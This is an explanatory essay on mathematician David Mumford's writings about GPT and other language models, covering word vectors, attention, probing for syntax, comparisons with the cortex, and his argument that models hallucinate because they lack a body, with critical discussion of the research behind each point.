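# David Mumford on ChatGPT and large language models: his account of their abilities and limits

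## Who Mumford is and where he wrote about language models

David Mumford (born 1937) is an American mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1974 for his work in algebraic geometry. In the 1980s he turned to the study of vision in computers and animals, and he is now professor emeritus at Brown and Harvard. In 2014 he began a blog, where he has written about school algebra, Spinoza, rogue waves and the meaning of quantum theory. Some posts concern artificial intelligence, and a few of these, written between 2020 and 2024, discuss language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Mumford attributed the fluency of these programs to features he thought they share with the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, and their errors to their lack of senses and a body.

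### From algebraic geometry to vision

Algebraic geometry is the study of the shapes that polynomial equations define, as x² + y² = 1 defines a circle. Mumford worked in it for about thirty years and was especially drawn to moduli spaces, in which each point represents a whole shape of a given kind. In *Numbers and the World*, a collection of essays that grew out of the blog, Mumford (2022) describes how he came to leave the field. He and another mathematician, Jayant Shah, talked about artificial intelligence at a meeting in Ravello, then set out to learn the relevant computer science and neurobiology. He says he began in 1982.

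Their guide was David Marr, a neuroscientist who had argued that a single theory of the computation should underlie intelligence in both computers and brains. Marr advised starting with vision, which he considered simpler than thought in general. Mumford worked on vision for about twenty years, encouraged that animals as different as octopuses and people had mastered it. He retired from teaching in 2007. Marr's premise helps to explain why Mumford, in his later writing about language models, judges a program partly by how closely its workings resemble those of a brain.

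### Neural networks, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

A neural network is a function that consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A procedure called gradient descent sets the weights from data. The programmer starts with examples for which the right output is known, runs the network on them, and measures the error, for instance as the sum of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the right ones. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would grow if that weight increased. The procedure moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. In his lectures, Mumford likes to train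 a toy network of 12 weights in front of the audience until it can tell points inside a circle from points outside it.

The design of neural networks began as a simplified model of nerve cells. A weight stands for the strength of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, and a unit's output stands for the rate at which a neuron fires. In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*, Mumford (2020) lists three simplifications in this model: that only the firing rate matters, that a neuron just adds up its inputs, and that the connections never form loops. He immediately adds that none of them is true. He therefore doesn't take the textbook analogy at face value when he compares networks with brains, and focuses on later changes to the design that he thinks made it more like a real brain.

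A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its training needs no human labels, because the network predicts a hidden word in existing text and its prediction is compared with the original word. A network that can predict the next word can also write, by adding its prediction to the text and repeating the process. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model with 175 billion weights. In its original form, it continued whatever text a user gave it, so it might follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

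OpenAI made ChatGPT, a conversational service, by further training a successor of GPT-3 on sample conversations that people had written and on people's rankings of its replies, so that it would respond to a request instead of merely extending it. The company opened the service to the public in late November 2022, and Princeton Alumni Weekly reported millions of visits before OpenAI had begun to sell subscriptions. When Mumford wrote about GPT-3 in 2020, he was discussing the raw predictor, which few people outside the field had ever used.

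### Grammar as the structure of all thinking

Long before he wrote about language models, Mumford had a theory about what an intelligent machine would need. He formed it at Brown, in talks with the mathematicians Ulf Grenander, Stuart Geman and Elie Bienenstock. He thought that reasoning was statistical rather than based on fixed rules, and that every form of thinking had a grammar.

Mumford (2009), in *Is There a General Structure for Grammars?*, describes Grenander's "pattern theory", which holds that the patterns in one class of signals, such as speech, often turn up in others, such as images. Its method is to build a random process whose products look and feel like samples of the real world, then use Bayes' rule to infer which hidden causes probably produced a blurred or ambiguous signal. Bayes' rule turns the probability of the evidence given a cause into the probability of the cause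 given the evidence.

Mumford explained the second part for a general reader in the blog post *Grammar isn't merely part of language* (Mumford, 2016). The post responded to a dispute between the linguists Noam Chomsky and Daniel Everett. Chomsky holds that a mutation gave early humans a "language organ", which forces a universal grammar on every language. Everett had learned Pirahã, an Amazonian language that appears to lack embedded clauses and much else that Chomsky's grammar requires. Mumford thought both were wrong, because grammar is far older than speech. By a grammar he meant any structure that is hierarchical, has interchangeable parts, and obeys constraints on how the parts fit together. Linguists draw a sentence's structure as a parse tree, a diagram of how the words group into phrases and the phrases into a whole, and Mumford argued that an image has a grammar in this sense too.

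His example is a photograph of a football match, with a tree diagram of its parts that he got from the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu, his co-author on an earlier paper about the grammar of images. The whole picture is at the top, and it divides into a person in the foreground, the field and the stadium. Each of these divides again, and this could continue down to patches about three pixels square. Nearly all such patches are either uniform or contain an edge, a bar or a blob. Mumford compares them to phonemes, the smallest sounds of speech; the same patches can make up any scene, much as the same sounds can make up any sentence.

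In the question "Which problems did you say your professor said she thought were unsolvable?" the verb "were" has to agree with "problems", nine words earlier. Chomsky's followers had used agreement at such distances to argue that language has special machinery. Mumford answered with a picture in which a man's arm partly hides a tepee and the tepee partly hides some trees. The trees reappear on the far side, and their colour there has to match the colour of the trees on the near side. He argued that if vision also has to respect constraints between separated parts, the skill is not unique to speech, and the brain probably had it before speech.

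That is a good argument against a language organ, but it shows less about how a mind or a machine handles such constraints. A tree may describe a football scene very well without anything in the viewer's head constructing one, and Mumford ended the post by calling the cortical mechanism a major open question. Yet he did go further than description in the 2020 commentary, where he counts himself and Zhu among the researchers who had argued that explaining thought requires "some sort of graphical representation", meaning an actual network of labelled parts and links.

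Neural networks threatened this stronger claim. Their code contains no explicit grammar or trees. Their advocates said that a plain architecture would learn whatever structure it needed from data. Mumford admits in the book that he dismissed this idea "as wishful thinking" for almost three decades, until the successes of the 2010s made that impossible. A small revision in Chapter 8 shows the shift. The chapter reprints the 2016 post with more examples, including Russian word order and the grouping of people into clans and corporations. The post had simply attributed agreement between distant words to some old skill of the cortex, but the chapter refers the reader to experiments with neural networks for a possible answer.

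### The texts, 2019 to 2024

Mumford discusses language models only within essays on the brain, consciousness and the future of his grandchildren. His remarks on the GPT series come to a few pages and were never meant as a systematic assessment.

Mumford began the sequence doubtfully with the post *Can an artificial intelligence machine be conscious?* (April 2019), in which he recalled half a dozen cycles of boom and bust in AI and gave reasons why the boom then under way might end the same way. He acknowledged what the networks had achieved. Statisticians had warned that a model with enough weights to fit a complicated dataset would also fit its chance features, and so would fail on new data. The networks had avoided this problem, and Mumford thought it fair to say that no one knew how.

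His objection came from the theory of grammar. A network that detects a face outputs only a label. It doesn't show that it found the eyes first and then looked for the other features where they should be, and it never identifies a recurring pattern in its data as something new that deserves a name. Mumford wanted programs that would output the parts as well as the label, and he thought AI could not get near human intelligence without them. He also wanted a network that could run in reverse and generate an image of a car, including its wheels and doors. He wrote that attempts at this were "not yet ready for prime time". That judgment was soon out of date, since by 2022 anyone could have a program draw a picture from a line of text. The rest of the post is about emotions, animals and the experience of time, and a sequel followed in July.

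Eighteen months later, in October 2020, Mumford took a quite different tone in a blog post titled "The Astonishing Convergence of AI and the Human Brain". He put a version of it on the preprint server arXiv the same month, under the more sober title already mentioned. He argued that word vectors, the attention step in newer networks and the ease with which both networks and brains grow in size all bring the programs closer to the cortex. He also softened his position on grammar. An experiment with BERT, a Google language model from 2018, persuaded him that a network can pick up the syntax of a sentence without displaying it, and he concluded that the trees of his theory "may merely be implicit".

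This was a concession, since in 2019 Mumford had asked for the parts to be visible. He dropped that demand but raised the old complaint in another form. He reasons that if thinking has to work with hidden structure, people will find it hard or impossible to know why any future AI has reached its conclusions.

GPT-3 was a few months old at the time. Mumford mentions it twice in the commentary, once for its size and once for an absurd answer it gave about human anatomy. Most of what he says there about language in neural networks is based on BERT, a much smaller model that learned to fill gaps in sentences, whereas GPT-3 learned to continue them. Readers who take the commentary as an explanation of ChatGPT are therefore applying it to a later and rather different system. That may well be justified, but Mumford had not done so himself in 2020.

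*Numbers and the World* (Mumford, 2023), a 241-page book published by the American Mathematical Society, has three chapters on AI, neuroscience and consciousness. Chapter 9 revises the 2020 commentary, and Mumford introduces it as the record of a "change of heart". Some of the revisions reflect changes in the field. In 2020 he wrote that transformers, the network design behind the language models, had made no impressive headway in computer vision, while in the book he writes that they are "only beginning" to make some.

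The draft on his website is dated August 16, 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but he added figure credits that autumn, and chapter 9 ends with a note on lectures that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene gave in 2023. The cover date therefore does not show when he wrote any particular sentence. *Old Posts included in AMS Book* (Mumford, 2023) links to the posts as they first appeared.

His most direct statement about the GPT programs comes from a talk he gave in Beijing on July 17, 2023. He posted the text, *Consciousness, Robots, and DNA* (Mumford, 2024), on January 3, 2024, and it appears in the *Proceedings of the International Congress of Basic Science* (2023) under the heading of a lifetime award. Only the first of its four sections is about AI. The others cover the seat of consciousness, the experience of "now", and a speculation that copying errors in DNA put whole organisms into quantum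 superpositions. Mumford always writes "GPT" rather than "ChatGPT", and he says the series had stunned the world. Here he makes the argument about the missing body. He also expects robots with all the usual human abilities "fairly soon", in contrast to the warnings of a bust four years before.

The last text is *Letter to my Grandchildren-2* (Mumford, 2024), posted that August. In March 2020 Mumford had written to his grandchildren about the power of AI and of genetic engineering to transform their lives, and in the new letter he reports that the first of these "has come true in spades in just a few years". The remark is easy to overread because he makes it in passing, as a comment on how much AI has changed the world, and gives no technical reasons. Nearly all of the letter is about rising seas, the American national debt, and two books on the collapse of civilisations that had left him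 much more pessimistic.

A June 2026 copy of Mumford's website lists no post devoted to AI after January 2024. His latest entry there, from January 2025, is about the nature of evil. The list covers only the blog, so he may have discussed newer models since then in talks or interviews.

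## His explanation of the models' fluency

Mumford attributes the fluency of language models to how they represent words, relate each word to its context and learn grammar. He is struck that all of this keeps working as the networks grow. At each step, he looks for a counterpart in the cortex.

### Words as vectors

The position of "king" in a dictionary carries no information about kings. In 2013 a team at Google published word2vec, a program that learns from text to represent each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Mumford calls this a breakthrough. He says that words which often occur near each other get nearby vectors. More exactly, words get nearby vectors when similar words surround them. "Monday" and "Tuesday" have nearby vectors because the same words surround both, whether or not the two appear in the same sentence.

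In the book, Mumford gives the best-known example. Take the vector for "king", add the one for "female" and subtract the one for "male", and the closest word vector is the one for "queen". Here is the sum with invented vectors of only two numbers, the first standing for royalty and the second for maleness:

king = (0.9, 0.8), male = (0.1, 0.7), female = (0.1, −0.7), queen = (0.8, −0.6)

king + female − male = (0.9 + 0.1 − 0.1, 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.7) = (0.9, −0.6)

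The result is 0.1 away from "queen" and 1.4 away from "king". Real vectors have hundreds of unlabeled entries, and royalty and sex are directions that each involve many of them. The example also makes the method look a little more accurate than it is. Researchers who run such tests usually exclude the starting words from the search, and when they don't, the nearest word is often "king".

Mumford is interested in word vectors mainly because of a parallel with neurons, which he called "a major convergence". In the 1960s the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that each cell in a cat's primary visual cortex has a preferred stimulus, such as a bar at a certain angle. Cells in higher visual areas, however, responded to varying degrees to a huge number of combinations of features, so the information seemed to lie in the joint activity of many cells, which is called a distributed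 representation. If the whole cortex worked like the primary visual cortex, there would instead be a cell that fires only when you look at your grandmother, and another for each word you know. A word vector is also a distributed representation.

### Attention

Word2vec gives each word a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a mortgage lender. The transformer, which another Google team introduced in 2017, adjusts each word's vector based on the words around it.

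It does this with components called attention heads. A head multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors. The query stands for what the current word needs from its context, the key for what a word has to offer, and the value for what that word will contribute if the two match. To measure the match, the head takes the dot product of the current word's query q with each context word's key k, which means multiplying the corresponding entries and adding up the results. Mumford's formula for one head, in lighter notation, is

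output = Σ w_α v_α, where w_α = exp(C q·k_α) / Σ_β exp(C q·k_β)

Here α and β run over the words of the context, v is a value vector, and C is a constant that keeps the scores from growing too large. The fraction, known as softmax, turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose a head is processing "it" in the sentence "Anna dropped the cake because it was hot". This example uses only two context words, with invented scores of 2 for "cake" and 0 for "Anna". Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, for "cake" and 1/8.39, or about 0.12, for "Anna". The head's output is 88% the value of "cake" and 12% the value of "Anna". The transformer joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds the product to the original vector for "it".

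Mumford counts the weights that this requires. The 2017 design had 6 layers with 8 heads each, and every head has 3 matrices that turn 512 numbers into 64:

6 × 8 × 3 × 64 × 512 = 4,718,592

He rounds this to 5 million. The count covers only the encoder, the half of the design that reads the input, and it omits the matrices that mix the heads' outputs. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, each of which turns 12,288 numbers into 128. The same multiplication for GPT-3 gives about 43 billion, a quarter of all its weights.

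### Grammar without a visible tree

Mumford considered one experiment on BERT among the most convincing demonstrations of what transformers do. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether BERT's vectors contain parse trees, although its training data included none.

They began by turning a tree into a set of distances. In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "chef" and "was" are one link apart in the tree, while "store" and "was" are four links apart, though they are neighbours on the page. Anyone who knows all the distances can redraw the tree by joining the words that are one link apart. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a single matrix B that would make the following hold for every pair of words i and j, where h is a word's vector in BERT:

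‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

They left BERT unchanged and fitted B to newspaper sentences with known parse trees. Then they used B on new sentences, connected the words into a tree by the shortest predicted distances, and counted how many links were right. For the best layer of BERT-large, 82.5% were right, and for the smaller BERT-base, 79.8%. Linking each word to the next one gets 48.9%. The best baseline, which mixed in context through a layer of random, untrained weights, got 59.8%.

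Mumford's figure of 80% is therefore about right, but he writes of recovering "the true parse tree", and the score is the share of links that are correct. A 20-word sentence has 19 links, so about three would be wrong. If errors fell at random, only one such sentence in forty would have every link right. He also says that some 20 dimensions were enough, but accuracy kept rising until B had 64 or 128. In the book he says BERT's vectors have 512 entries, the size in the 2017 transformer, but BERT-large's have 1,024.

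Mumford makes a more serious slip when he describes BERT as an encoder plus a decoder that writes out sentences. BERT has only the encoder half of the transformer, with a small output layer that predicts hidden words. The GPT models have only the decoder half, and they predict each word using only the words before it. The evidence for implicit grammar therefore came from the encoder half, which ChatGPT lacks.

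Even so, the result understandably made him stop asking for visible trees, since one matrix was enough to recover most of the trees' links from BERT, which displays no trees. The distances also suggest how a network might handle agreement between separated words, because a subject and its verb are one link apart in the tree however many words come between them. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the experiment, Hewitt tried four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The predicted distance between the two stayed short in all four, even where the rest of the tree was wrong.

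Mumford thought the experiment explained much of why these programs translate so well. This went beyond the evidence, because Hewitt and Manning had tested only English, but later work gives it some support. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a follow-up with a multilingual version of BERT, in which the same matrix recovered tree distances in every language tested.

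The weak point in Mumford's explanation is the step from finding a structure in the model to saying that the model uses it. In 2020 he wrote that BERT finds the syntax and uses it to fill in the missing word. In the book he rightly added "presumably". Hewitt concedes in the blog post that a probe, a small model trained to extract something from a larger one, shows only what it can extract. The probe may even have learned the task itself. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes giving probes a second task with random answers for each word. The large model can't have learned those answers, so a probe that does well on them must have learned them itself.

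The score also depends on the tool. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the probe with an ordinary parser of the same size, and the parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested probes on "Jabberwocky" sentences, which are grammatical but made of nonsense, so that word meanings give no clue to the structure. Scores fell on these sentences. BERT still beat a simple baseline by 20.4 percentage points in one comparison, but GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, dropped below the baseline on one of the two probes. The GPT-2 result is a reason for caution in applying Mumford's explanation to ChatGPT.

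Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) follows the 2019 protocol with 64 dimensions. The method's limits have also become clearer. A distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two words depends on the other or what kind of link joins them. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) adds angles to show both. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes tend to link words just because they are close together in the sentence, and that they do poorly on deeply nested structures.

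To learn whether a model uses the structure, one has to change it and see whether the output changes. In *What if This Modified That?* (2021), Tucker, Qian and Levy altered the vectors inside BERT-based models until the probe indicated the other reading of an ambiguous sentence. In some of the models, the predictions changed to match. Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2021), instead removed grammatical information from BERT's vectors and found that how well a probe can read a property is a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on it. The causal evidence thus supports Mumford's "presumably" for some models and some constructions, but a high probe score alone isn't enough to support it.

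### Scaling

Most things need a new design when they get much bigger. Galileo argued that a house or an animal that kept the same proportions and materials would collapse under its own weight beyond a certain size. Mazur, one of Mumford's oldest friends, recalls this point in *On Numbers and the World*, his review of the book.

Mumford thinks the mammalian cortex is an exception. A mouse has about 13 million cortical neurons and a human about 16 billion, some 1,200 times as many, but both have the same six layers, cell types and basic areas. He acknowledges some differences among mammals, such as the large human prefrontal lobe and the simpler layers of whales. Neural networks are his other exception. The classroom network with 12 weights and GPT-3 with 175 billion both learn by gradient descent, and he finds it astonishing that such a simple method still works at the larger size. Mazur repeats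 the comparison approvingly but doesn't test it.

The two networks are an odd comparison because they share little besides a training method. The GPT series is a better example. OpenAI kept nearly the same design while increasing the number of weights from 117 million in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020, a factor of about 1,500. That is close to the increase from a mouse brain to a human brain, and it supports Mumford's narrower claim that one design can keep working across three orders of magnitude.

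The fact that both work at larger scales doesn't show that the networks and the cortex run the same algorithm. A sorting program can also handle a thousand times as much data, but it isn't a model of the brain. The networks and the cortex also scaled up in different ways. OpenAI trained the first GPT on about a billion words and GPT-3 on some 300 billion words and word fragments, while a person lives perhaps forty times as long as a mouse.

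Learning by gradient descent works because a computer can calculate how each weight affects the error. How a brain might do this for its synapses was still an open question in 2018. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) gave the example of a tennis player who hits the ball badly, whose brain would have to work out which of its 100 trillion synapses caused the error. Even the idea that the cortex has a single algorithm is a hypothesis. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) called the prospect extremely attractive, but found no theory that clearly explained everything the cortex does.

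### The comparison with the cortex

Some of the similarities Mumford lists between artificial networks and the brain are older than the transformer. Engineers had found that networks often work better with links that skip a layer, and the cortex isn't rigidly layered either. They also used a technique called dropout, which sets a share of the units to zero during training so that the network learns to work without them, much as people can still think when some of their neurons malfunction.

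Mumford's boldest proposal is that real neurons may be able to compute the dot products used in attention. A dot product requires multiplying two signals, but a standard unit only adds up its inputs. About two thirds of the neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, which have up to 30,000 synapses each in humans. Some of their dendrites, the branches that take in signals, have NMDA receptors, which respond when a new signal reaches a stretch of dendrite that is already active. This is roughly a multiplication, because the response is large only if both signals are present, whereas a sum can be large with only one. Mumford suggests that if synapses for the current word and a context word were side by side on the same branch, the cell could compute something like q·k.

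He says only that this is "quite conceivable", and he admits that there is no consensus about what dendrites compute. He also concedes one difference that he expects to be permanent. Units in a network pass on real numbers, but neurons send identical spikes and can vary only their number and timing. Mumford doesn't discuss a further difficulty, which is how the brain would keep the keys and values of earlier words. Softmax needs the scores of all the context words together. A transformer has the vectors of those words available in full, but a listener hears one word at a time.

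Recent evidence is mixed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) reports that a modern network needs between five and eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Such networks also have no obvious place for neuromodulators, slow-acting chemicals that spread across brain regions and change how they behave. These differences weigh against any likeness between artificial and biological neurons, but Mumford had largely given up that likeness when he called the textbook neuron a caricature.

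The evidence in his favour comes from comparing activity in brains and models. Researchers record people's brains while they read sentences, give the same sentences to a language model, and test how well the model's internal values predict the recordings. The same Quanta article reports that Ev Fedorenko's group at MIT found similarities of this kind between artificial networks and the brain. According to Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?*, a digest from January 2026, a team from EPFL, MIT and Georgia Tech revisited earlier findings of strong correlations between language models and the brain's language network. The team's paper, *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tracked models through their training and found that the match with the brain improved as they mastered grammar, and depended less on their later gains in knowledge and reasoning. Larger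 models did not reliably match the brain better.

The link with grammar fits Mumford's account fairly well, but the result on size does not support his argument from scaling. Correlated activity is also weak evidence about mechanism, because any two systems that track the same properties of a sentence will show some correlation. Other parallels with the brain are easy to find. A book excerpt in The Transmitter compares the transformer's outer loop, which feeds each new word back in as input, with the loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to produce sequences of actions. Mumford had looked for the transformer inside single cells. His proposal remains a guess about where to look until someone finds attention-like computation in living dendrites.

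### Opacity, face cells and features

Mumford predicts that future AI will be "hard to impossible to understand" because it will use distributed representations, in which no single unit has an identifiable meaning.

Mumford reached this conclusion too quickly. The experiment that had impressed him so much used one matrix to read most of a parse tree out of a distributed representation. Information spread over a thousand numbers is hard to find, especially for someone who doesn't know what to look for, but it can still be readable. Müller-Stach (2024), who reviewed the book in German and found its chapters on grammar and neural networks the most fascinating, hoped for better designs. He suggested that networks could be made more intelligent and easier to check by linking more than two units at a time, or by using elements of type theory, a branch of logic that assigns every expression a kind.

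Mumford qualified the conclusion in the note on Dehaene's lectures at the end of chapter 9. The lectures covered new work on "face cells" in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. Many of these neurons respond to one specific quality of a face, such as age, hair length or whether it is smiling. Mumford had earlier seen no reason why single neurons should respond to particular features of a thought. He now wrote that the content of thoughts may be accessible, to some extent, in recordings from single cells. He added that researchers had reproduced the recordings with an artificial network that passes its data through a layer of only a few units.

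Work on language models has since gone further in this direction. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to rewrite the activity inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet as a combination of a few "features" out of millions. One feature became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or a text that mentioned it in any of several languages. By strengthening this feature, the researchers made the model bring the bridge into unrelated answers.

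In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how features act on one another in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped produce the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Mumford feared that nobody would be able to find this kind of reason for a conclusion, so "impossible" was too strong, but "hard" was fair, since Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

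## His main objection: a model with no senses or body

Mumford's main objection to the models is that GPT has no senses and no way to move anything, so it can't perceive or act on the world beyond its text. As a result, he writes, "it makes stuff up", producing "hallucinations", or false statements presented as fact. He makes this objection in one paragraph of *Consciousness, Robots, and DNA*, which he posted in January 2024.

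### The argument

Written out as steps, the argument runs:

1. GPT has only text to learn from.
2. A system that has only text can't compare a sentence with the thing the sentence is about.
3. A system that can't make this comparison can't tell what is real from what isn't.
4. So GPT makes things up.

Mumford states the first and last steps and implies the middle two when he remarks that, for GPT, Santa Claus might as well exist as not.

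He compares GPT to a person who is blind and quadriplegic, and contrasts it with Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf but had touch and muscles and became a brilliant writer. The comparison illustrates the first step well, but it counts against the conclusion. People who are blind and paralysed don't invent court cases or cite nonexistent books. Keller wrote about colours and music, which she knew largely through other people's words. Touch gave her access to language, but she then learned much of what she knew through reading and conversation, as everyone does. People can also give up false beliefs without checking them firsthand, as children do when they stop believing in Santa Claus.

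The objection is also hard to reconcile with his earlier writing. In *Letter to my Grandchildren*, Mumford (2020) argued that a program has to understand a sentence to translate it accurately. He thought it a huge step that programs trained on text could learn "in some way the meaning of a sentence", and he credited them with a good bit of common sense. He said they needed eyes, ears and limbs to become smart robots, but he didn't suggest that without these they would lose touch with the truth. When he revised the letter for the last chapter of his book, he put the first "understand" in quotation marks and kept the claim about meaning. He never explains how a program that has learned the meaning of sentences and much common sense could be indifferent to whether Santa Claus exists.

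### The foot with two eyes

In the 2020 commentary, Mumford reports that GPT-3 answered "two" when asked how many eyes your foot has. He jokes that OpenAI must have left the song "Dem Dry Bones" out of its training. He doesn't name a source, but the exchange almost certainly comes from *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, a July 2020 blog post by the software engineer Kevin Lacker.

Lacker was trying to make GPT-3 fail. It correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but he guessed that some web page mentioned this, so he looked for facts too mundane for anyone to write down. GPT-3 got four of five questions about weights right, but wrongly answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. He then tried questions that no normal person would ask. GPT-3 answered that his foot has two eyes and that the sun and a blade of grass each have one.

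Lacker had started every session with OpenAI's standard sample of five sensible questions with confident answers. GPT-3 only continued text, and the most likely continuation of such a list was another confident answer. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the model is "not trying to be right" and showed that a different introduction changed the result.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a post on Arram Sabeti's blog, tested this at more length. The new introduction described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it gave examples of both. GPT-3 now answered "yo be real" to the question about the foot, but still said that a chicken has two eyes and a spider eight. It identified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Sejnowski's slides, *Brains and AI*, show the same effect with questions from the cognitive scientist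 Douglas Hofstadter. GPT-3 had given a record time for walking across the English Channel. Once the prompt said that it would reply "Nonsense" to nonsense, it did so, and still correctly said where the 1992 Olympics took place.

The foot example is therefore poor evidence for Mumford's objection that the model lacks a body. With the same weights and still no senses, the model could reject the question once the prompt made rejection a likely continuation. It is less clear what ability the new prompt elicited. The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and he ran an experiment to test this (Davis 2022). Some results on Sabeti's blog fit that suspicion. GPT-3 also said "yo be real" when asked why Hawaii has so many rainbows, a sensible question that resembled a nonsense example in the prompt.

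Sabeti's blog also has examples that support Mumford's objection better than the one he chose. In them, GPT-3 said that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox and that a person can walk to Mars. These are mistakes about size and distance, which people learn partly by moving around and handling things.

### Why models make things up

Most hallucinations are of another kind, such as the wrong date of birth for a minor scientist or the title of a paper that doesn't exist. Eyes and hands would do little to prevent these errors, because people look such facts up too.

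Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the errors without mentioning senses. Their account starts with training on text, from which a model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spellings, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, they predict that a newly trained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The prediction uses an old statistical result that the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the share not yet seen. A model that has learned to sound like its data will produce plausible dates even for birthdays it hasn't seen.

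Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than honesty, as it does for a student in a multiple-choice exam. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

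p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering at 90% confidence earns 0.6 points on average, and answering at 50% loses 1.

OpenAI published a comparison alongside the paper. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% of the time, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time and wrong 26%, because it declined to answer the other 52%. The newer model answered no more questions correctly and, like the older one, had no body, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers.

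Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who also found the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, identified part of the mechanism behind such refusals. They reported that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when someone asks the model a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress this group. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't, so asking what sport he plays produces a refusal. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. The model can also give false answers without this intervention. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model incorrectly attributed a well-known paper to him.

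This is a problem for the third step of Mumford's argument, since a model with only text had learned a signal for what it does and doesn't know. But the signal depends on how familiar someone is, and Santa Claus is as familiar as anyone. To classify him correctly, a model has to use what people have written about him, including the many texts that call him a legend.

One version of the objection survives all this. Animals that misjudge a ledge or a predator get hurt, so having a body in a dangerous world discourages overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues similarly write that people learn to express uncertainty "in the school of hard knocks". On this view, a body is useful because it makes errors harmful to the animal. A scoring rule can also penalize errors, at least for questions whose answers someone can check.

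### Whether text alone can carry meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, defends more carefully Mumford's second step, that text gives no access to the things it is about. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn what speakers intend, because its training data contains only the expressions.

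Their thought experiment has two English speakers stranded on separate islands and connected by an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the speakers after cutting the cable. It handles small talk well, but then the other speaker reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to build a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

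Today's chatbots can give advice about bears, but this doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because the training text is full of such advice and the octopus had none. Even if Bender and Koller are right about understanding, that wouldn't establish Mumford's claim, which is about truth. A phone book can be entirely accurate without understanding anything, and people can understand every word they say and still be wrong.

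Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply to the claim about meaning in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They separate five things that people call grounding, and argue that the one in dispute is reference, the link between an internal state and the thing in the world it is about. In the philosophical theories they draw on, a state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so, because evolution or learning selected it for that purpose. Learning to predict text selects mainly for success with text, but in ChatGPT's further training, people rated its replies partly on whether they were true. Mollo and Millière conclude that this can give some of the model's internal states the function of tracking the world. They also argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

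The weakest part of this reply is its reliance on human raters, who often can't check an answer and may reward one that merely sounds right. Still, the reply shows that a model can have a causal connection to the world through other people, which is also how Keller got most of her knowledge.

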